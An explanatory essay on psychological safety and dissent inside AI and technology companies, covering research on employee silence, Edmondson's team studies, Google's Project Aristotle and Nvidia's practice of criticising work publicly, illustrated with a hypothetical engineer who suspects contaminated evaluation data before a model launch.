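# Psychological safety and dissent inside AI and technology companies

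## Why employees keep disagreement to themselves

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as disagreeing or admitting a mistake, without being embarrassed or punished. Organisational psychologists study it together with dissent at work, including who objects, to whom, about what, and what happens to them afterwards. Both matter wherever people low in a hierarchy know things that people higher up need to know. This is the case in AI companies, where the engineers and researchers who train and test a model usually see its faults before executives, regulators or customers do. Whether they mention those faults depends partly on what consequences they expect for themselves.

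A hypothetical case shows why an employee might keep a concern to herself. An engineer at an AI company works on evaluations, the tests a developer runs on a model before release. The evening before a launch, she notices that the model's score on a safety test looks too good. She suspects that some of the test questions leaked into the training data. If so, the model may have learned those questions and would do worse on new ones. She isn't sure, and checking would take a week. Her manager designed the test, and a vice-president will attend the review meeting at nine the next morning.

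An employee who suspects a problem with an upcoming launch may doubt that anyone will listen, because everyone already treats the launch as settled and she has no proof. If she is wrong, she becomes the person who nearly delayed a launch for nothing, and if she is right, she embarrasses her manager, who writes her performance review and influences her bonus, in front of the vice-president. She would also be asking for a delay after a dozen colleagues, some of them friends, gave up weekends to make the date. Speaking up would mostly benefit users and shareholders, and few people would notice that she had prevented a failure.

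Made-up numbers can show how an engineer's interests conflict with her company's. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is faulty. Releasing a faulty model would cost the company $10 million, a week's delay would cost $400,000, and speaking up has a 25% chance of winning the delay. The company's expected gain if she speaks up is 0.25 × (0.3 × $10 million − $0.4 million), or $650,000. She also thinks there is a 10% chance she will get a reputation for being difficult, which would cost her $30,000 in lost bonuses and promotions, and she expects credit worth $10,000 if the company listens and she turns out to be right. Her own expected result is 0.25 × 0.3 × $10,000 − 0.1 × $30,000, a loss of $2,250. So even if her boss isn't cruel and she isn't timid, she has a reason to stay quiet, although the company's expected gain is almost 300 times her expected loss. This calculation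 leaves out her conscience and any harm to people outside the company, which would lead some engineers to speak up anyway.

In *The Fearless Organization*, the Harvard Business School professor Amy Edmondson (2018) describes the same imbalance without numbers. Speaking up mainly benefits the organisation or its customers, and that benefit is delayed and uncertain, while silence benefits the employee immediately and almost certainly. Job descriptions do little to correct this. *Empowered to Break the Silence* argues that employers mostly can't write speaking up into a job, so nobody scrutinises or punishes an employee who doesn't volunteer a concern. An engineer must report her test scores, for example, but nobody can require her to report that she feels uneasy about them.

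### Voice, silence and exit

*Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) defines voice as informal, voluntary communication of ideas, concerns or information about problems to someone who could act on them, with the aim of improving things. Silence means withholding that input, so an engineer who has noticed nothing wrong and says nothing is not silent in this sense. Managers can easily miss the difference. *Reading the Wind* points out that leaders tend to gauge voice by counting suggestions, and a low count may mean that people have nothing to add or that they are withholding what they have.

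People keep quiet for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. *I feel I have no voice*, an article about hospital doctors in Ireland, distinguishes "acquiescent" silence, where people would like to speak but expect nothing to change, from "defensive" silence, where they fear what will happen to them. A promise of no retaliation may help an engineer who is afraid, but it won't help one who raised three concerns last year and never got an answer.

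The term "voice" comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines how people respond when a firm, state or other organisation they belong to gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or try to repair it from inside, which he called voice. Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organisation, makes people slower to leave and so gives voice more time to work. Hirschman also observed that easy exit can weaken voice, because the members who care most about quality are often the first to go. At AI companies, a well-regarded engineer may find it easier to accept a rival's offer than to raise a disagreement at work.

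Hirschman defined voice broadly, as "any attempt at all to change" an objectionable state of affairs, including protests meant to stir public opinion (quoted in Nieberle and Fladerer's *Voice Echoes*, 2025). Psychologists have since narrowed the definition. Morrison's *Employee Voice and Silence* (2022) leaves out talk that stays among peers and whistleblowing to outsiders. An open letter from AI researchers to the public therefore counts as voice under Hirschman's definition but falls outside most of the psychological evidence, which concerns people talking to their bosses.

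Whether employees speak up also depends on what they have to say. Liang, Farh and Farh (2012), in *Psychological Antecedents of Promotive and Prohibitive Voice*, distinguished promotive voice, which offers new ideas for improvement, from prohibitive voice, which raises concerns about practices, incidents or behaviour that harm the organisation. An engineer who proposes a better test for the next model is using promotive voice, while one who tells a meeting that tonight's result may be worthless is using prohibitive voice, which listeners can more easily mistake for complaint or attack.

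Liang and colleagues surveyed 239 employees in China in two waves and had supervisors report how often each one spoke up. They compared three motives: psychological safety, a felt obligation to bring about constructive change, and a sense of being a valued member of the organisation. According to a summary from one author's university (HKUST, 2013), all three were associated with more promotive voice (offering ideas) and more prohibitive voice (warning about problems). Felt obligation was the strongest predictor of promotive voice, and psychological safety of prohibitive voice. Feeling safe therefore seems to matter more for giving warnings than for offering ideas. Supervisors could only report what reached them, and a survey of this kind can't rule out that employees felt safer because earlier warnings had gone well.

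*The Social Aftershocks of Voice* (2022) similarly found, in three studies including a preregistered experiment, that people felt proud after promotive voice (suggesting improvements) and anxious after prohibitive voice (raising concerns about problems).

### What people hold back

The best-known evidence on silence comes from *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003), which is based on interviews with 40 full-time employees. They worked in consulting, financial services, new media, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other fields, and were recruited from four part-time MBA classes at a large urban university. In sessions of 25 to 45 minutes, the researchers asked whether people felt able to raise problems with those above them, what they had kept to themselves, and why.

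Thirty-four of the 40 interviewees (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue with a superior. (Six reported no such occasion, although Edmondson's later retelling says that every interviewee stayed silent.) About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up, 23% said they were not comfortable at all, and the rest could speak only to some people or about some subjects. The topic people most often felt unable to raise was the competence or performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%), followed by problems with how the organisation worked or ideas for improving it (35%). Disagreement with company policies or decisions was mentioned by 22.5%, and ethical or fairness issues by 20%.

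| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 interviewees |
|---|---|
| Fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Worry about upsetting or harming someone else | 20% |

Interviewees could give several reasons for staying silent, and a third cited their own inexperience or low rank. Fear of formal punishment came fourth, and people worried more about their standing with colleagues. Milliken and colleagues suggest that once a person is known as a troublemaker, others trust her less and leave her out of conversations. She then finds it harder to get cooperation, which hurts her work and then her career. One woman in financial services said that after such a label it becomes "very, very difficult to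 get any work done". An engineer who relies on other teams for data, computing time and code reviews could fear this more than any threat from her manager.

Employees also learned from one another to stay silent. Of the 34 who had held something back, 26 believed that colleagues knew about the same issue and were equally reluctant to raise it. Some had learned to keep quiet from their own experience, and others from seeing what happened to people who spoke up. An advertising employee had "seen people's throats torn out for raising concerns" about broken promises and doubted she could face the same treatment.

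The sample was small, young and fairly inexperienced. Participants volunteered for a study they knew was about speaking up, so people with a story to tell may have been more likely to take part. But the researchers suspected that MBA students like to see themselves as outspoken, which would make them under-report silence. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how common silence is across the economy. The reasons participants gave for staying silent are more useful, because they were describing particular occasions.

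### Unspoken rules

Fear of a particular boss doesn't fully explain why employees keep quiet. Edmondson and James Detert, a fellow management researcher, interviewed more than 230 employees of a large multinational technology company, from all levels, regions and functions, about times they had and hadn't spoken up. When asked why he had kept an idea for speeding up production to himself, one manufacturing technician replied, "I have kids in college." The interviewers expected a story about somebody who had lost a job for speaking up, but there wasn't one, and the technician conceded that everyone knew the company never fired anybody.

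Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, gave a name to what they thought was going on. Implicit voice theories are beliefs that people hold without examining them, about when it is dangerous or out of place to speak up at work, and why. From the interviews they drew five:

- Don't criticise something the boss may have helped create. Bosses, one employee explained, "may feel personal ownership" of the work in question.
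- Don't speak without solid data. Anyone who questions a superior's ideas "had better have proof".
- Don't speak up when the boss's own boss is present, since the boss would take it as "undermining and insubordinate".
- Don't say anything negative about the work in front of a group. Go to the boss in private first, so that you don't "cut his legs out from under him".
- Expect speaking up to hurt your career. Criticising a project would be "a career ender at our place".

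By raising her hand at nine o'clock, the engineer would break the first four and risk the fifth.

Detert and Edmondson's interviews at one company might have revealed only that company's habits, so they next studied managers from many other firms. The managers read short fictional scenes, including one about an employee with an important correction for the boss. They were significantly more likely to say they would offer the correction in the version where the boss was alone than in the one where the boss's own boss was in the room. In two further studies, the researchers built questionnaires to measure the five beliefs and found that these beliefs predicted silence even after accounting for the usual explanations, such as personality, attitudes and working conditions.

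Some of the rules employees follow about speaking up are reasonable. An engineer may well get further by raising a concern privately before a meeting than by challenging someone in public, and a manager can't investigate every hunch. The rules cause trouble when people apply them without thinking, in situations that don't call for them. People can usually state these rules if asked, but they miss how the rules affect their own behaviour, according to Knoll, Neves and colleagues in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*. The reluctance to speak up sometimes feels less like intense fear than like "a sense of inappropriateness", as Detert and Edmondson wrote in a passage quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*.

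Detert and Edmondson traced employees' beliefs about speaking up to childhood lessons from parents, teachers and coaches. Knoll and colleagues doubted that this was the full explanation, which would leave employers able to do little about the beliefs, and surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 organisations. Members of the same team tended to hold similar beliefs, and those shared beliefs helped to explain people's motives for silence even after the researchers controlled for how open the manager was and how welcoming the organisation seemed. The beliefs were also linked to manager openness, which suggests that a good manager can weaken them. The survey measured each team only once, so it can't show how long that takes, and an engineer with a friendly new manager may keep following rules she learned under the last one.

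### Disagreement about the work and about the company

The engineer's doubt is technical dissent, which is disagreement about how the work is done, for example over a design, a test result or a launch date. A colleague at the same meeting might think the company shouldn't sell the model to the military at all. That is dissent about direction, which is disagreement about what the company should be doing, including whom it sells to and how much risk it accepts.

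Technical dissent is easier in some ways than dissent over the military contract. The engineer and her manager both want a valid test, and a rerun with fresh questions would go a long way towards settling who is right. A dispute over the contract can't be settled that way. The people who can change it sit several levels up, they may have staked revenue and reputation on it, and an objection can sound like an accusation about their values. In Milliken and colleagues' interviews, most of those who could speak up only to certain people or on certain subjects said they could raise problems with specific tasks and projects but not more general concerns about the organisation. They were only a handful of people, but their answers are a reason not to assume that engineers who freely criticise each other's code would also challenge the chief executive.

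Technical disagreements can be hard to separate from disagreements about risk. An engineer who says a test is broken is making a technical point, but if everyone accepts the result and she argues that a 2% failure rate is too high for release, she is disputing how much risk the company should take. Managers who want to avoid discussing risk can treat her objection as technical and ask for more data.

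A second distinction is between public criticism and public shaming. Public criticism is criticism of someone's work in front of colleagues, while public shaming demeans the person in front of them, whether or not it also addresses the work. If the vice-president tells the meeting, "These questions may have been in the training data, so we can't rely on this score," that is public criticism of the manager who designed the test. "How did anyone this careless get hired?" is public shaming, even if the test is flawed.

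The line between correction and humiliation is harder to draw in practice, since a person may feel humiliated by a remark meant as plain correction, and a boss's words hurt more than a peer's. The distinction still matters because it affects what witnesses learn. A not-for-profit employee told Milliken and colleagues that when he offered new ideas in a meeting, senior managers looked at him as if he were crazy, and unkind emails followed. He is now careful before he speaks. Others in the meeting could have learned the same caution by watching.

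Executives and researchers propose different ways to get employees to speak up, or to decide which arguments belong at work. Advocates of psychological safety hold that people raise doubts and admit errors early, and do better work, when they trust that nobody will humiliate or punish them for it. Others hold that leaders should criticise work bluntly in front of everyone so that the whole company can learn from each mistake. Some executives want staff to argue hard about the product but leave political and social disputes outside the office, so that the company can concentrate on its mission. Others hold that employees who challenge the company itself need contracts, laws and formal channels to protect them from retaliation, however friendly their team may be.

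## The case for psychological safety

Advocates of psychological safety believe that people hold back bad news mainly because of how they expect their colleagues to react. Edmondson (1999) laid out the reasoning in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*. Teams improve when their members ask for help, share information, experiment and talk about errors. These all carry the same personal risk as raising a concern, so people may avoid them even when the team would gain. Members who feel safe give more weight to the team's gain, so the team hears about more of its problems, fixes more of them and does better work.

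On this account, feeling safe helps customers only indirectly, through what people then do. Edmondson also conceded that learning takes time and may not be worth it in routine work. A team on a machine-paced assembly line has less use for questions than a team designing a new product, which can't know in advance what will succeed. Engineers who test a new AI model are much more like the product designers.

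The term is older than Edmondson's research. The organisational psychologists Edgar Schein and Warren Bennis used it in a 1965 book on changing organisations through group methods, where they argued that people need psychological safety to feel secure and capable of changing. In 1990 William Kahn applied it to individuals in *Psychological Conditions of Personal Engagement and Disengagement at Work*, where he used it to mean a person's sense that she could be herself at work without damage to her image, status or career. Edmondson treated it as a belief that a team shares, so two teams in the same company can have quite different levels of it.

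A close-knit team isn't necessarily safe in Edmondson's sense. Members of a cohesive group may avoid challenging one another, a pattern the psychologist Irving Janis called groupthink. Edmondson also distinguished psychological safety from trust, which concerns what one person expects of another. Safety includes trust, but it describes the climate of the group, and therefore what members expect to happen when they speak in front of everyone.

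### Why better teams reported more errors

An unexpected result led Edmondson to study psychological safety. In the early 1990s she joined researchers who were counting medication errors in hospitals, and her task was to find out whether well-run units made fewer. The study covered eight units in two urban teaching hospitals, according to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a practitioners' summary of the 1996 paper. For six months trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports. Edmondson surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists about leadership and working relationships, and 159 replied.

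Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days across the units. Unexpectedly, the rate was higher in units whose members thought highly of their nurse manager's coaching (a correlation of .74) and in units whose members rated their own unit's performance highly (.76). Taken at face value, these correlations would mean that good leadership was harming patients.

The better units still had higher reported error rates when Edmondson allowed for how ill their patients were. She then suspected that these units were only more willing to report their errors. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, spent time in each unit and ranked all eight by how openly people discussed mistakes. That ranking matched the error rates closely, with one unit out of place. In the most open unit, the nurse manager thought it essential not to punish people for errors.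 In the most authoritarian one, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

A further check separated the errors by how the investigators had found them. Errors known only because somebody volunteered them correlated .79 with the manager's coaching. For errors that also appeared in patients' charts, the correlation was .31 and not statistically significant. If well-led units had been more careless, their charts should have shown more errors too. Harmful drug reactions that no human error had caused were unrelated to leadership, as one would expect. With only eight units, though, a correlation has to be very high to be significant, and the one for the study's direct measure of willingness to report errors (.55) was not.

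Edmondson had wanted to know which teams make fewer mistakes, but she found that the number of recorded mistakes also depends on whether people admit them. A hospital that rewards its units for low error counts may therefore be rewarding them for not reporting errors, and the units that most need to improve may report the least about what to fix. The same problem could affect an AI company that compares its teams by how many faulty evaluations they report.

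Edmondson could not show that the open units were safer for patients, because nobody knew how many errors went undetected. She treated the idea that open units make fewer real mistakes as speculation. The study did establish fairly well that the climate varied inside a single hospital. She told Harvard Magazine (*Secret Errors Kill*, 2001) that it was "a characteristic of a small work group" and depended a lot on particular doctors and nurse managers. In the open units, managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. In the punitive ones, they tended to wear business suits, and a nurse quoted in the magazine had been "made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad".

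### Fifty-one teams at a furniture company

Edmondson's 1999 study tested the idea outside medicine, at a manufacturer of office furniture with about 5,000 employees, which she called "Office Design Incorporated". She first sat in on eight team meetings and conducted 17 interviews, listening for how people described asking questions, admitting errors and disagreeing. From what she heard she wrote a survey. Seven of its statements measured psychological safety, and team members marked how accurate each one was on a seven-point scale. In paraphrase, they were:

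1. The team often holds a mistake against the person who made it.
2. Members can bring up problems and difficult issues.
3. People here sometimes reject others for being different.
4. Taking a risk on this team is safe.
5. Asking teammates for help is difficult.
6. Nobody on the team would deliberately undermine my efforts.
7. My teammates value my particular skills and make use of them.

Agreeing with the first, third or fifth of the seven statements lowers the score. Only the second is about raising problems. The rest are about blame, acceptance, help and respect, which Edmondson took to be the reasons people do or don't speak up. All seven concern the team, so an engineer could give her team the highest score and still expect trouble if she criticised one of the chief executive's decisions.

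In all, 427 employees from 51 teams completed the survey. They worked in sales, manufacturing, management, product development and other areas. Edmondson also surveyed two or three managers outside each team who received its work, and 135 of them rated the teams' learning and performance. These outside ratings matter because people who like their team may rate everything about it highly.

Edmondson first had to show that psychological safety belonged to teams and wasn't just a matter of some people being more trusting than others. She used the intraclass correlation, which is near zero when teammates agree with one another no more than they agree with people on other teams. It was .39 for psychological safety and .03 for how motivated people felt, which one would expect to vary from person to person. In the analysis of all 427 individuals, the type of team (such as sales or product development)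 made no significant difference to how safe people felt once she accounted for the leader's coaching and the team's access to information and resources, but the particular team they were on still mattered.

Next she looked at learning behaviour, her term for activities such as seeking feedback, discussing errors and testing assumptions. The table gives the main results for the 51 teams. Each coefficient is the expected difference in the rating between two teams one point apart on psychological safety.

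| What was rated, and by whom | Coefficient for psychological safety |
|---|---|
| Learning behaviour, by team members (seven-point scale) | .76 |
| Learning behaviour, by outside managers (five-point scale) | .46 |
| Performance, by outside managers (seven-point scale) | .67 |
| The same performance rating, with learning behaviour included | .25 (p = .42) |

The first two rows support the claim that safer teams learn more. Differences in safety accounted for 63% of the variation in learning when members did the rating and 35% when outsiders did. The lower figure is the better guide, because the higher one comes from the same people rating both safety and learning on the same day.

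The last two rows show a mediation result. If one team scored a point higher than another on safety, outside managers would probably rate its work about two-thirds of a point better. But if the two teams also reported the same amount of learning behaviour, the expected gap would shrink to a quarter of a point, which is too small for this study to distinguish from zero. Learning still predicted performance (.60, p < .05). Edmondson concluded that safety improves performance through learning, because people who feel safe ask questions, admit mistakes and experiment, and those habits produce better work.

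The results are consistent with that conclusion but don't prove it. A p-value of .42 means that the study failed to detect a remaining link, which doesn't show that there is none. The p-value implies a plausible range of about −0.4 to 0.9 for the remaining coefficient, which includes the original .67. Members' scores for safety and learning were also so closely correlated (.80) that a sample of 51 teams gives little chance of separating their effects.

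Confidence in the team's ability mattered less than safety. Edmondson had expected people to speak up more if they thought their team could make good use of what they said. Once she accounted for safety, that confidence did not help explain members' own ratings of learning, although it still helped somewhat to explain outsiders' ratings.

Dissent also appears in two of the seven statements in the survey of learning behaviour. One is about whether people speak up to test assumptions, and the other is about whether the team handles differences of opinion privately, which lowers its score. So Edmondson counted open argument in front of the group as part of what a safe team does, contrary to the common workplace rule that criticism should be raised privately beforehand.

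Her visits to individual teams show how this looks in practice. The members of one self-managed team, which stained furniture parts, used to respond to complaints about drips in the finish by looking for faults in the complainer's work. Now, one of them said, they thanked the person and fixed the part. When they doubted their own work, they asked colleagues to look at it without mentioning the worry, so that they would get an honest answer. The team kept learning even though the company left it short-staffed by repeatedly moving members to other jobs. Another team, which prepared brochures for dealers, scored 3.9 on psychological safety, while two others with the same task scored 5.0 and 5.9. Its members worked alone on their own assignments, and one complained that the leader "doesn't want to know if things aren't going well".

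Edmondson's study of 51 teams at one furniture maker found that psychological safety varied between teams, that teammates largely agreed about it, and that it was associated with behaviour that outsiders could see. The study can't show what caused what, because she measured everything at roughly the same time. A team that does well may relax, blame people less and so come to feel safe. She acknowledged this limitation, along with the small sample, the single company and her inability to separate psychological safety conclusively from trust. The outside managers also did not clearly distinguish learning from performance. Their ratings of the two correlated .81, so they may have been giving one overall judgement of each team. Later researchers have repeatedly found the link with learning, but mostly with one-off surveys too, as Hirsch notes of a 2017 meta-analysis in *Five questions about psychological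 safety, answered*.

### Google's Project Aristotle

Google made the idea famous with Project Aristotle, a study it began in 2012 to find out why some of its teams did better than others. The journalist Duhigg (2016) reports in *What Google Learned From Its Quest to Build the Perfect Team* that the researchers spent more than a year looking for the right mix of personalities, skills and backgrounds and found no pattern. Teams with almost the same kinds of people could perform very differently. The researchers then looked at unwritten rules, such as whether members interrupted each other, and found too many patterns, some of them contradictory. When they read the academic work on psychological safety, what employees had told them began to make sense. One engineer, for example, had described his team leader as "direct and straightforward, which creates a safe space for you to take risks".

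Google's *Understand team effectiveness* (2015) describes how researchers studied 180 teams (115 engineering project teams and 65 sales groups) with a median of nine members. They considered judging engineers by lines of code or bugs fixed, but a team that fixes more bugs may also have created more. They instead combined ratings by executives, team leaders and team members with sales results against quota. The researchers conducted hundreds of interviews and drew on more than 250 staff survey items, including one on whether people felt safe "expressing divergent opinions to the team". They then used over 35 statistical models to search for factors that predicted several of the outcomes in different kinds of teams.

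Google reported five such factors, in order of importance:

- psychological safety;
- dependability, meaning that members finish good work on time;
- structure and clarity about roles, plans and goals;
- meaning, or whether the work matters personally to those who do it;
- impact, or whether they think it makes a difference.

Seniority, team size, workload, members' individual performance and consensus decision-making were not significantly connected with team effectiveness at Google. The finding on consensus suggests that a good team there didn't need everyone to agree.

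Announcing the findings in *The five keys to a successful Google team*, Rozovsky (2015), an analyst on the project, called psychological safety "far and away the most important" of the five. She wrote that people on safer teams were less likely to leave, brought in more revenue and were rated "effective" by executives twice as often. Google's current guide more loosely attributes these advantages to teams with "a stronger team culture". Rozovsky also reported that teams which adopted a new habit, such as opening each meeting with a risk somebody had taken that week, raised their safety ratings by 6%. She gave no figure for comparable teams that changed nothing.

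Google's guide and Rozovsky's post don't include the data, coefficients or model descriptions an outsider would need to repeat the analysis, and no technical paper on the project appears to be public. So readers know the order of the five factors but not how far the first is ahead of the second, or how much of a team's success all five explain. These details matter because researchers who try hundreds of variables in dozens of models will find some strong results by chance, and Google did not say whether it checked the five factors on new teams. Team members also provided both the answers about safety and one of the effectiveness ratings, so part of the link may come from contented people rating both highly.

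Psychological safety is widely said to explain 43% of the variation in team performance. Pretty's *Project Aristotle* (2024) attributed this figure to Google's data, along with 19% higher productivity and 31% more innovation, but cited no source for any of the three. The 43% figure is in neither Google's guide nor Rozovsky's post, and no primary source for it has come to light. It would also be surprisingly high, since safety accounted for only about 22% of the variation in performance as rated by outside managers in Edmondson's 1999 study (the square of a correlation of .47). The World Economic Forum's *The 5 things you need to make your teams more effective* (2019) reported that teams with high safety scores beat their sales targets by 17% on average, while those with low scores missed them by up to 19%. These sales figures don't appear in Google's guide or Rozovsky's post either.

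Project Aristotle therefore adds less evidence than its fame suggests. A capable research team with good access and a fairly large sample reported that Edmondson's idea held up among software engineers and salespeople, but readers have to rely on Google's account of how strongly it held up.

### What the term does not mean

As the idea spread, so did versions of it that its advocates reject. *What People Get Wrong About Psychological Safety* (Edmondson and Kerrissey, 2025), a *Harvard Business Review* article, lists six misunderstandings. Edmondson and Michaela Kerrissey, a management scholar at Harvard's school of public health, kept hearing them from executives and consultants.

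Edmondson and Kerrissey hold that psychological safety is almost the opposite of being "nice", though people often confuse the two. Being nice frequently means withholding an honest objection, whereas a psychologically safe discussion may be quite uncomfortable. Their example, according to Psych Safety's *What People Get Wrong About Psychological Safety*, is President Kennedy, whose advisers kept their doubts to themselves before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. In the missile crisis a year later, he used a process designed to force candour.

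Psychological safety does not guarantee that people get their way. Colleagues should hear a speaker out, but her manager may listen carefully and decide against her. Leaders can still punish real misconduct. An engineer who asks for a week's delay and loses the argument has not lost her psychological safety, unless someone later punishes her for asking.

Edmondson and Kerrissey argue that psychological safety doesn't promise job security. By their definition, a company can cut staff without making anyone less safe to speak, but it can't fire someone for giving a warning. When an outspoken engineer leaves in a round of layoffs, though, her colleagues can't easily tell whether she was let go for speaking up, and they may assume she was.

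Companies also misunderstand how to create psychological safety. Executives can't do it by announcing a policy, because it is "built in a group, interaction by interaction", as Patient Safety Learning quotes the article. It doesn't have to start at the top, and Edmondson and Kerrissey tell managers to begin with their own team. According to the Marshall Memo's (2025) summary, they close by advising managers to explain often what the team is trying to do and why it matters, to ask good questions and push discussions to a conclusion, and to set regular times for honest appraisal of both the work and the way people talk to each other. All of this depends on the goodwill of the people in the room, and none of it gives an employee anything she could enforce.

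The complaint that Edmondson has answered most often is that safety lowers standards. She calls this "a very sticky misperception" in *Psychological Safety Does Not Equal “Anything Goes”*, and replies with a grid that treats safety and standards as separate scales:

| | Low standards | High standards |
|---|---|---|
| **High psychological safety** | Comfort: people get on well and don't push themselves | Learning and high performance: people raise problems and are expected to solve them |
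| **Low psychological safety** | Apathy: people do the minimum and protect themselves | Anxiety: people work hard and hide what is going wrong |

The engineer with the suspicious test score would fare differently in each cell. In the comfortable team, she mentions her doubt and everybody thanks her, but the launch goes ahead. In the anxious team, she says nothing because the date is fixed and nobody wants to be the one who missed it. The business magazine SUCCESS describes this kind of team as one that "withholds information to protect itself". The top right cell is the only one where she speaks up and the team reruns the test.

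The grid responds to the charge of softness, but it is a way of sorting teams, not a finding about them. Edmondson's 1999 survey did not measure standards, so it can't show that safety and high standards together beat either alone. It also doesn't show how a manager could raise one without lowering the other. Edmondson and Kerrissey, who disclosed paid consulting for Google (and in Edmondson's case Microsoft too), say that uncertain work needs both. Most executives would agree, including those who criticise people's work in front of the whole company. But those executives disagree with Edmondson about whether such criticism raises a team's standards or makes it less safe to speak up.

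## The case for criticising work in front of everyone

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI models run on, in 1993 and has run it ever since. He deliberately corrects people's work in front of their colleagues. Advocates of psychological safety worry about how a public rebuke affects the person who receives it and the people who watch. Huang thinks more about what the rest of the company doesn't learn when a boss gives the same criticism in private.

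### How Nvidia's meetings work

A typical chief executive has five to seven direct reports, Shibu (2026) estimates in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Never Has One-on-One Meetings*. Huang has several times that number, though the counts differ. He said 60 or more in a March 2026 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*) and 55 in a talk that Royle (2024) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has a no one-on-one meetings rule*. A current Nvidia manager said about 40, according to McLaughlin in *CEO Jensen Huang Runs Nvidia With a Strong Hand*.

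Huang holds no regular one-to-one meetings with these people. Half an hour a week with each of the 60 would take 30 hours. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that someone instead presents a problem to the whole group and "all of us attack it", so an expert on power supply can object to a plan for cooling. People may stop listening when a topic doesn't concern them, but Huang said of anyone who could have helped and didn't, "I'm going to call them out." Silence can therefore draw criticism at these meetings, while most employers never notice when an employee keeps a useful thought to herself.

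The meetings are meant to end in a decision. The journalist Tae Kim, who interviewed more than 100 people for his book *The Nvidia Way*, told Hickey in *Nvidia’s rise to the top* that perhaps 20 people argue a question out with Huang once and then carry out the result. Amazon opens its meetings with silent reading of a memo, but Huang wants people at a whiteboard, where colleagues can see straight away if a speaker hasn't thought something through.

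He also wants everyone to hear the same thing at the same time. He told his Stanford audience, as Royle reported, that he never gives one direct report information that the others may not have. He bans private meetings, but says he will "drop everything" for a direct report who asks to see him.

Staff at every level email their teams and executives short lists, known as "Top-5 Things", of what they are working on and what they have noticed, including customers' complaints, rivals' moves and possible delays. Huang reads about 100 a day, according to Founders' *How Jensen Works* (2025), an admiring podcast that includes long readings from Kim's book. He thinks formal reports are too watered down by the time they reach him (Ma, 2024, *In the age of Slack and Zoom, Jensen Huang still swears by*), and he told Kim that he wants to catch "weak signals" before they become obvious. He doesn't send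 out a list of his own because he fears that everyone else's would start to resemble it.

An email like this would help the engineer who suspects that test questions leaked into the training data. She could list her suspicion as one of her five items the evening before the launch meeting. Her manager would still read it and might resent it. But everybody at the company sends these lists, so hers would look routine, and she wouldn't have to contradict her manager aloud in front of the vice-president.

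### Huang's reasons

Huang gave his main reason in a 2024 conversation with Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe. "Feedback is learning," he said, as quoted by CFO Brew (2024), and he asked why only one person should learn from it, as happens when a manager takes somebody aside. He thinks other people's mistakes are the best ones to learn from. He also said that he is wrong about half the time, according to Xataka On's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Hates One-on-One Meetings, With One Exception*. He thinks people benefit even then, because they hear how he reached his view and can learn to reason through a problem themselves.

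His second reason is office politics. Huang told Kim that Nvidia was "plenty political" when it was small, and over the years he noticed how people protected their turf and ideas. He came to believe that a leader who shares information with two or three favourites gives them power over everyone else. In an interview at Stanford's business school, he compared the ordinary company hierarchy to an army whose soldiers must die in battle without asking questions (Stanford GSB's *Jensen Huang on How to Use First-Principles Thinking to Drive Decisions* (2024)). He said he would like his employees to "question everything".

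Kim and Huang's other admirers add arguments about speed and respect. Put together, the case runs roughly like this:

1. People improve faster when they know exactly what is wrong with their work. A manager who softens the message is deciding on their behalf that they can't bear it, so bluntness is a form of respect. Huang tells staff, "You're adults here. You can handle this."
2. A leader who criticises everybody singles out nobody. "You can't show me something without me giving you some criticism," Huang said in an interview quoted by Fore (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang admits he criticizes everything his 42,000-plus employees show*. He compared himself to a Taiwanese parent, who goes back to loving the child as soon as the criticism is over.
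3. One conversation in front of 30 people is quicker than 30 conversations. Kim argues that other chief executives lose time and delay decisions by taking executives aside to spare their feelings.
4. An executive who lobbies the boss privately can make claims that nobody present is able to check. If she has to argue in the meeting, the people who know better can answer her.
5. The embarrassment of one person is therefore a price worth paying. In Huang's words, "We are not optimizing for not embarrassing somebody."

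The first four steps are plausible, but the fifth depends on how much the people watching will hold back afterwards, which none of the steps takes into account. Suppose 30 people see a colleague criticised for an error that cost $50,000, and each of them has a 2% chance of making the same error in the coming year. If the lesson halves that chance, the company's expected saving is 30 × 1% × $50,000, or $15,000. Now suppose each of the 30 will also come across one fault that year that will cost $50,000 unless somebody reports it. If seeing the criticism makes each of them one percentage point less likely to report the fault, the company's expected loss is the same $15,000, which cancels the gain. These numbers are invented, and a smaller effect on reporting would leave the company ahead. Experiments on rudeness and humiliation give some idea of how large the effect is.

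### The chip that failed

The best-known example of Huang's method is his reaction to the NV30, a graphics chip that reached customers in 2003 and performed badly. According to the passages of Kim's book read out on Founders, Huang criticised the chip's engineers at a meeting of the whole company, asking, "Is this the piece of shit that you intended to build?" He said the chip's architects had done a "shitty job", and later invited an executive from the retailer Best Buy to tell the staff about customers' complaints.

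Stephen Witt told a gentler story about the same product in a 2023 *New Yorker* profile of Huang. In it, Huang had the managers responsible for the noisy graphics card explain to a few hundred people every decision that had led to the failure, but he did not fire them. Presenting one's failures this way became a ritual that many employees enjoy. One long-serving executive told Witt that you can see quickly who is going to last at the company and who isn't.

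Both events may have happened, but they are different practices. The managers' presentation is close to a blameless postmortem, a review of how a failure happened that doesn't assign personal fault, except that the people at fault stood on the stage. The outburst was mostly about the work, but it demeaned the people who did it, which brings it close to public shaming. Staff and journalists now retell both stories as company legend, so it is hard to know how often either kind of meeting takes place.

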